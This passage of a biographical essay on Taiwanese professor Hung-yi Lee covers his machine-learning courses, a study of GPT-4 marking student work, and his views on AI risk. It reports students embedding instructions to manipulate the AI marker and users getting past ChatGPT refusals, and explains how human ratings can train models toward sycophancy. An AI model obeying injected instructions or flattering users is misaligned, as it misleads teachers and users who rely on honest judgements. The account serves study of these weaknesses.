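where η sets the size of the step. Start with y = x, so that w is 1 and b is 0. The two slopes are −380 and −18. With η at 0.0001, w rises to 1.038, b rises to 0.0018, and the loss falls from 29 to about 16.6. Repeating this many times leads to the best line. Lee's early lectures demonstrated gradient descent with the video games Age of Empires and Minecraft, judging by the titles in Class Central's *Machine Learning*.

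The explanation works well for teaching because the same three steps apply to systems as different as a spam filter and a translation system, which have different inputs, outputs and sets of functions. Students can also check each step separately when something fails. The explanation doesn't cover whether the function that works best on past data will work well on new data, and Lee spent much of the course on that problem.

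### Pokémon, Digimon and a wrong answer

Many of Lee's examples come from games and anime. In the 2022 slides, the standard problem across lectures is telling Pokémon from Digimon, two Japanese franchises full of similar-looking monsters. Lee uses it with labelled pictures to illustrate supervised learning, and again for anomaly detection, where the classifier has to output "I do not know" when the picture shows neither.

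The best example is in the lecture on explainable AI, which is about finding out why a model gives an answer. Lee's classifier for telling Pokémon from Digimon got 98.4% of test pictures right, which seemed excellent given how similar the creatures look. But all the Pokémon pictures were PNG files, and most of the Digimon ones were JPEGs. The PNG files had transparent backgrounds, which turned black when the program loaded them. The classifier was telling the two apart by background colour and might not have used the monsters' appearance at all.

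The test pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures, so the test could not reveal it. In terms of the three steps, the search succeeded because it found a function with a very low error, but the data allowed an easier function than the one Lee wanted. Medical and industrial systems can fail in the same way, but students can follow this example without medical knowledge.

Some of the jokes need more background. Lee introduced BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, through Bertolt Hoover, a character from the anime *Attack on Titan* who can turn into a giant. The *National Taiwan University* page of csdiy.wiki, a volunteer guide for people teaching themselves computer science, recommends the course partly for its humour and its Pokémon. It estimates that the course takes 80 hours and rates its difficulty at four stars.

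### Generative AI takes over

Lee traces his next course to a conversation after a machine-learning class in spring 2023. Someone asked him how to make a machine sort articles by topic. He started to explain how to label examples and train a classifier, then asked why the person wanted to know. When he heard it was for a start-up, he said to forget all that and just use ChatGPT.

He tells the story in *生成式人工智慧導論* ("Introduction to Generative AI"), his slides for a new course in spring 2024. The start-up's whole classifier could be one instruction listing six news categories, followed by the article. Lee still thought it was important to be able to build a model, but he wanted students to recognise when they didn't have to.

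The course had no prerequisites in AI, mathematics or programming. According to NTU Highlights' *Unveiling Generative AI*, several departments in the College of Liberal Arts made it a compulsory or elective course. Lee said it was not a course in using ChatGPT, since nobody needs a semester to learn that. He compared generative AI to magic and promised to explain how the tricks worked.

Lee defined generative AI as machines producing complex, structured objects, according to *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, a viewer's notes on the lectures. "Complex" means that the possible outputs are nearly impossible to list. For example, 1,000 Chinese characters can form 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, different 100-character texts, whereas a classifier picks from a short list. A language model chooses one piece of text at a time, each from a fixed list, so generative AI still fits Lee's idea of a search for a function.

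The course had ten assignments, and even beginners had to train models, including one with seven billion parameters. Lee pointed out that this would have been extraordinary in 2019, when GPT-2 was new. He warned students that training is slow and the results are hard to control, and compared these bad experiences to a vaccine with mild side effects.

Generative AI got its own course in 2024 and became the focus of the main machine-learning course in 2025. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) has almost nothing left of the old fifteen-part plan. Its lectures cover AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), the inner workings of language models, reasoning, and ways to edit or merge trained models.

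That autumn Lee combined the two in "Introduction to Generative AI and Machine Learning", a course of ten lectures and ten assignments for students at many universities. The schedule from National Taiwan University (2025) starts with how generative AI works and how to use it. The basic ideas of machine learning, which had opened the 2016 course, come in the fifth lecture. Lee taught mostly by livestream from a small classroom and encouraged students to watch from elsewhere. The assignments required Python, but he said people who couldn't program could still earn at least six marks out of ten by following the assistants' instructions.

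The spring 2026 edition is more advanced, and a beginner would struggle to start there. The first lecture in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) explains how AI agents work by taking apart one of them, OpenClaw. Later lectures cover how to make language models answer faster, how they handle very long inputs, and how they might correct and improve themselves. The course page offers the first lecture of the autumn 2025 course as optional material, and the autumn slides recommend the 2021 and 2024 videos as preparation. The older recordings are still useful because the newer courses have less room for the basics.

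### GPT-4 as a marker

Lee told his 2024 students that they could use AI to write their assignments and he would use AI to mark them. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), with Lee as last author, reported the results in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*. Of the 1,028 students, about 80% were in electrical engineering and computer science, and most of the others were in liberal arts.

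OpenAI's GPT-4 marked six of the ten assignments. The teaching team wrote a prompt for each, with the criteria, a place for the student's text and a fixed format for the score. GPT-4 had to discuss the work before scoring it, and a simple program then extracted the score.

Unusually, the students ran the marking themselves. MediaTek provided a platform and gave each student an allowance of $0.50 a day, enough for about 80 attempts over a two-week assignment. Students could revise their work or run the marker again, and submit whichever result they liked best. The team chose this system because it didn't have the staff to handle complaints from a thousand people.

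At the end of the semester, 838 students agreed to share their answers to a survey. It asked how acceptable they would find several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Students can't see the marking instruction or use the marker | Over half of engineering students and about 47% of liberal arts students found it unacceptable |
| Students can test their work, but must pay | Over 66% found it unacceptable |
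| Free testing, and teachers run the final marking | About 74 to 78% found it acceptable |
| The same, with no right to dispute the mark | Over half found it unacceptable |
| Free testing, and students submit their chosen result | The most acceptable |

Students disliked paid access even more than no access, because richer classmates could buy better marks. Their preference for the last option is unsurprising, since they had used it and it gave them the most control over their marks.

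The marker had several faults. About 51% of students had got output that didn't follow the required format and had to run it again. About 22% thought it had given them a lower mark than the criteria called for, and 12% a higher one. It was poor at judging the rhythm and form of Tang poems, for example. Around 150 students complained that the same work got different marks on different runs, and one compared it to "spinning a slot machine".

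That randomness matters a lot when students can choose their best result. A piece of work with a 10% chance of full marks on each run would have a 65% chance of getting them at least once in ten runs, and would almost certainly get them at least once in 80.

About 47% of students admitted trying to manipulate the marker by writing instructions to it in their submissions. One such submission scored 94 out of 10 in all 20 of the team's reruns. The rules did not forbid this, because Lee's team thought the weakness was worth learning about, but they had not expected so many attempts. They improved the instructions for later assignments, but students reported that the marker was still easy to fool.

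The team had more success catching manipulation afterwards. They asked GPT-4 to re-examine the submissions for one assignment, and it flagged about 44% of students, the same share that had admitted manipulation on that assignment. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students. The team did not change the marks because they had not told students about the second check.

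Chiang and colleagues advise teachers to publish the marking instructions, give every student free access, and let students dispute any marks the teachers produce. They also recommend setting clear rules on manipulation and checking beforehand that the model can judge the task. They warn that their students had accepted AI marking when enrolling and were probably more interested in AI than most. Among engineering students, 51% tried manipulation, compared with 27% of liberal arts students.

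The study is good evidence of what students will accept and how such a system fails, but much weaker evidence that the marks were fair, because it did not compare them with teachers' marks. Chiang and Lee's earlier experiment had found only modest agreement between models and teachers on individual stories, and a student's mark depends on that kind of single judgement. Lee has still kept AI marking. For the autumn 2025 course, he warned students that the system could make mistakes and promised a way to appeal.

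### The audience and the copies

The counts for Lee's audience come from different years and measure different things.

| When | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Over 4 million | Views of his YouTube channel |
| October 2019 | 48,000 | YouTube subscribers |
| Spring 2021 | Over 1,000 | Students in his machine-learning class |
| Spring 2024 | 1,028 | Students in his generative AI class |
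| Autumn 2025 | 2,080 | Planned places in the cross-university course |
| Spring 2026 | About 700 | Planned size of his machine-learning class |
| 2026 | Over 350,000 | YouTube subscribers |

The newest subscriber count, from National Taiwan University, is more than seven times the 2019 figure. The 2021 class size comes from Ko-tik Lee, who designed two of that year's assignments. The 2025 figure comes from NTUT's course plan, *生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論*, which reserved 1,000 places for National Taiwan University and 20 for each partner university. That leaves room for 54 partners, though the plan doesn't show how many students took up the places. National Taiwan University limited the size of the 2026 class and held lotteries for places, so the smaller class doesn't mean that interest fell. The university also welcomed people who weren't enrolled and gave them everything except marking by the teaching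 assistants.

YouTube's counts leave out much of Lee's audience in mainland China, where the government blocks the site, so his total audience can't be worked out from his channel. His former page linked to copies that someone had posted on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, for people who couldn't reach YouTube. Volunteers at Datawhale, a mainland open-source learning community, also turned his lectures into a written deep-learning textbook, *LeeDL-Tutorial*, and drew on his reinforcement-learning lectures for another, *Easy RL*. In Hong Kong, the Polytechnic University's library includes his playlists in its open teaching materials under the title *NTU Speech Lab*.

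### Is he the best-known?

People often describe Lee as the best-known teacher of machine learning in Mandarin. When 400 students were taking his course at once, a Taiwanese newspaper reported in a headline that he had earned the title of strongest YouTuber in Taiwan's AI world.

Hsuan-Tien Lin, a computer science professor at NTU, is the obvious comparison. Lin co-wrote the textbook *Learning from Data* and teaches two online courses in Mandarin, *Machine Learning Foundations* and *Machine Learning Techniques*, which have attracted more than 40,000 students in total. NTU has given him its Distinguished Teaching Award three times. Coursera's *人工智慧* lists 10,846 enrolments for Tian-Li Yu's NTU course on machine learning and its theory, also taught in Mandarin.

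Lee has 350,000 subscribers, almost nine times Lin's enrolment total, but subscriptions and enrolments are different measures of an audience. Subscribing takes one click, and a subscriber may never watch a full lecture. Plenty of people also watch without subscribing. Enrolling in a particular course usually suggests more commitment, though many who enrol never finish. Lin's total may count people twice if they took both courses, and it may leave out people who watch his lectures for free on YouTube. View counts don't show how many people watched, because one student who watches 30 lectures adds at least 30 views.

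A fair comparison would need the number of different people who watched a substantial part of each course, on every site, over the same period. It would also need to include mainland teachers such as Mu Li, who teaches deep learning on Bilibili. Lee is very probably the best-known university teacher of machine learning in Taiwan, given the size of the gap. It is plausible that he is also the best known in the whole Mandarin-speaking world, but these figures aren't enough to establish it.

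## Public role and what he says about AI

Lee also wrote about AI for general readers in the early years of his YouTube channel. He explained deep learning in a popular mathematics magazine, and then in March 2017 NTU's alumni magazine printed his article "機器考托福" ("A Machine Takes the TOEFL").

### A machine takes the TOEFL

The TOEFL is an English test that many universities require from foreign applicants. In the listening part, candidates hear a campus conversation or a piece of a lecture and choose the right answer from four. Lee wanted to find out how much spoken language a machine could understand, and many of his readers knew this exam. He built the system with four students and Lin-shan Lee. It worked in five steps:

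1. A speech recogniser turned the recording into text.
2. The system looked up each word's vector, a list of numbers learned from a large collection of English articles. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.
3. A neural network combined the words into a representation of each sentence.
4. An attention mechanism gave each part of the transcript a weight for its relevance to the question. Lee compared this to highlighting. The system went over the transcript several times and revised the weights.
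5. The system produced an answer from the highlighted parts and chose the option closest to it.

Lee illustrated the second step with slang. His laboratory had trained word vectors on posts from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. For 本魯, a self-mocking way to say "I" that comes from the word for "loser", the nearest words were other humble ways to say "I". The vectors could also solve analogies, usually by simple arithmetic:

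v(loser) − v(魯蛇) + v(溫拿) ≈ v(winner)

Here v is a word's vector, and 魯蛇 and 溫拿 are the English words "loser" and "winner" spelled by sound in Chinese.

The system trained on 717 old exam questions, and Lee tested it on different ones.

| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Ignore the recording and choose the option most like the question | 24.6% |
| Find the passage that shares most words with the question, then the option that shares most words with that passage | 31.2% |
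| Deep learning, average of several training runs | 48.8% |
| Deep learning, best single run | 55.7% |

Lee said cram schools teach the word-matching trick. Training involves chance, so results varied between runs, and he rightly reported the average as the main result. He joked that a candidate at this level probably wouldn't get into a famous American university.

The system did worst on questions about what a speaker implies. Lee explained that these questions need common sense about human society, which a machine can't get from old exam papers. It did best on questions about how a passage is organised and what follows from it. He hoped that a better version could listen to recorded lectures and answer students' questions.

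### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Lee's National Taiwan University lecture slides, *對 ChatGPT 的常見誤解* ("Common Misconceptions about ChatGPT"), start with a link to a video uploaded a week after the release. The first misconception is that developers wrote the replies in advance, so that when a user asks for a joke, the program picks one from a joke book. Lee showed that ChatGPT's output was different each time.

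His most direct answer about the dangers of AI comes from an interview on a weekly programme about misinformation, presented by Huang Chao-hui on Taiwan's Education Radio. The programme listing in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI對人類構成深遠風險?* (2023) ("Does AI Pose a Profound Risk to Humanity?") dates the episode to 7 May 2023. *只要掌握指令,就能掌舵AI?* ("Master the Instructions and You Can Steer AI?"), by 吳 and 張, gives a written account of the interview.

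### Will AI turn evil?

Lee answered by describing how developers make a model like ChatGPT, in three stages.

The first is pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Lee compares this to a word-chain game and has said that the training text ran to 300 billion words. In an example from his autumn 2025 slides, a model might follow 人工 ("artificial") with 智, the first character of "intelligence", with a probability of 0.5, or with 呼, the first character of "respiration", with a probability of 0.2. The program picks the next character at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

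Training usually measures each prediction by the loss

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the character that really came next. If that was 智, the loss is 0.69. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut it to 0.22.

A model that only continues text is a poor assistant. Ling-Chieh Kung, a professor of information management at NTU, gave an example in another episode of the programme, which the Taiwan FactCheck Center transcribed. A model might follow "Which is the highest mountain in the world?" with a list of options marked A, B and so on, because its training text includes geography tests. The second stage, supervised learning, addresses this by training the model to predict examples of good answers written by people.

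In the third stage, reinforcement learning, people judge whether the model's answers are good or bad but no longer supply answers themselves. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated higher.

According to 吳 and 張, Lee stressed that people choose the training data, supervise the model and give it feedback. OpenAI had given ChatGPT "politically correct" and "conservative" default settings, so it refused requests involving pornography or private information. When it did give an improper answer, it was often because a user had asked in a roundabout way. He concluded that a model becomes what people want it to be, so whether it turns evil depends on how they teach it.

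He was right that people shape a model at every stage, but the result can still differ from what they want. People chose the pictures and labels for his Pokémon classifier, and it still learned to rely on background colour. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but as he pointed out, users got answers anyway by asking in a roundabout way, which also counts against his conclusion.

The third stage has a further problem, because training uses ratings as a substitute for what people want. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer y the probability

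p′(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here p(y) is the answer's probability before this stage, r(y) is its expected rating, β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model starts with a 70% chance of answering honestly and a 30% chance of flattering the user. If human raters give honesty 3 points and flattery 4, and β is 0.5, the chance of flattery rises to 76%, even though nobody intended to build a model that flatters.

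Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says this happened to ChatGPT. According to Tang, ranking answers by individual preference produced a model that consistently scored well with raters but was also "extremely sycophantic", because people in one-to-one exchanges tend to choose short-term satisfaction.

Flattery is far from evil, but ratings can reward worse behavior in the same way. A rater who can't spot a mistake may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". Lee's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about responsibility than as reassurance. Developers choose how to collect ratings and can improve their methods, but good intentions won't be enough if the ratings reward the wrong behavior.

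### What his later lectures add

Lee's slides *AI Agent* describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. That is more exact than his radio answer, because a model trained this way learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, whether or not people wanted it. The slides also contrast agents with the usual way of using AI, in which a person gives explicit instructions and the system carries them out one at a time. A person gives an agent only a goal, such as solving a research problem, and the agent works out the steps. This leaves more room for it to reach the goal in a way the person didn't intend.

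National Taiwan University lists a lecture by Lee on pretraining and alignment for 28 March 2025. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. That November, Lee also lectured on how developers train generative AI and on post-training, the stages after pretraining.

In spring 2026 he gave two lectures under the heading "How to educate a model", then two on how models can improve themselves, according to National Taiwan University. He was still comparing training to teaching, as he had on the radio. The lecture topics don't show whether he would still give his 2023 answer. Self-improvement makes that answer harder to defend, because people directly choose less of a model's training as it learns more from its own output.

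In his 2023 interview, Kung discussed an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, that called for a six-month pause in developing AI more advanced than GPT-4. He shared some of its concerns and expected tighter regulation, but he doubted that any company would stop while its rivals continued. He did not expect AI to destroy humanity within a few years, partly because it had a brain but no hands or feet.

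Less than three years later, Lee wrote on the opening slide of his spring 2026 course that AI used to talk but not act. His example was the agent OpenClaw, which he had told to start a YouTube channel. It made a profile picture, wrote a description of itself and proposed a video about AI agents. Once a person approved the idea, it searched the web, wrote a script, made slides, recorded a synthetic voice and put the video together. It then asked for an opinion and uploaded the video after a person approved it. Because the agent did everything between those two approvals, Kung's point about hands and feet is no longer very reassuring.

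### Advice on work and learning

On the radio in 2023, Lee predicted that skill in giving AI instructions would come to distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones. He called these instructions "spells" and said good ones take practice. He recommended treating ChatGPT as a personal assistant that can't yet guess what people leave unsaid. Someone who wants a text polished, for instance, should say whether the model may change the wording or only correct the grammar. For a summary, the user can specify the length, format and main points.

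Lee suggested giving ChatGPT examples when a description isn't enough. He mentioned a Taiwanese style of writing that mixes English words into Chinese sentences. ChatGPT might not pick up the style from a definition, but it could from sentences like "我要去Meeting" ("I'm going to a meeting").

He also warned that ChatGPT was not a search engine and was unreliable for checking facts. That advice was sound in May 2023 but soon needed updating, since Lee's March 2024 slides listed web search among ChatGPT's features. The same slides repeat his slogan from the radio interview, adapted from a line by John F. Kennedy: don't ask what ChatGPT can do for you, ask what you want it to do. He added on the slide that the right instruction can "possibly" get you help.

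In another set of slides from March 2024, Lee put less weight on spell-like prompts, telling students that instructions need no special format and that a clear description of the task is enough. He now compared the model to a new assistant who has ordinary knowledge and understanding but knows nothing about your situation. This advice is practical because it tells people to include the background that a capable stranger would lack.

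The slides still have a section on "magic spells", most of which come from other researchers' findings. They include telling the model to think before it answers and putting emotional pressure on it. One technique, asking the model to explain its answer, comes from Cheng-Han Chiang's work in Lee's laboratory. Lee warned that the spells don't work for every model or every task. In the radio interview, he had also cited a finding that two copies of ChatGPT gave more accurate answers after questioning each other.

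Lee's prediction about workers has held up only partly. Special wording matters less if a plain description will do, and even less if an agent can plan the steps itself. People still have to know what they want and recognise whether they got it. Kung was more relaxed about the technical side because he thought that by the time everybody had to learn a tool, it would be easy to use. He worried more that students would skip the basics, and he had them look for mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, which they could only do if they knew the subject.

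Lee gave a lecture on how AI agents affect work on 13 March 2026, using academic research as the example.

### Honours and posts

National Taiwan University lists two honours for Lee from outside his field, without giving years. One is Ten Outstanding Young Persons, an annual Taiwanese award for people aged 40 or under. For the other, the Taiwanese business magazine *CommonWealth* included him among the influential figures shaping the future of AI in Taiwan.

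He is also one of the professors at NTU's Top-tier Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AI-CoRE). Lin-shan Lee, his former supervisor, is its principal investigator, and Hsuan-Tien Lin is another member. The centre runs a competition called Teaching Monster, which Hung-yi Lee publicised in his first lecture of spring 2026.

National Taiwan University also lists him in its researcher database as co-principal investigator at the Intel-NTU Connected Context Computing Center. These are all academic posts, and none involves advising the government. The magazine's description of him as influential isn't evidence that he has shaped policy.
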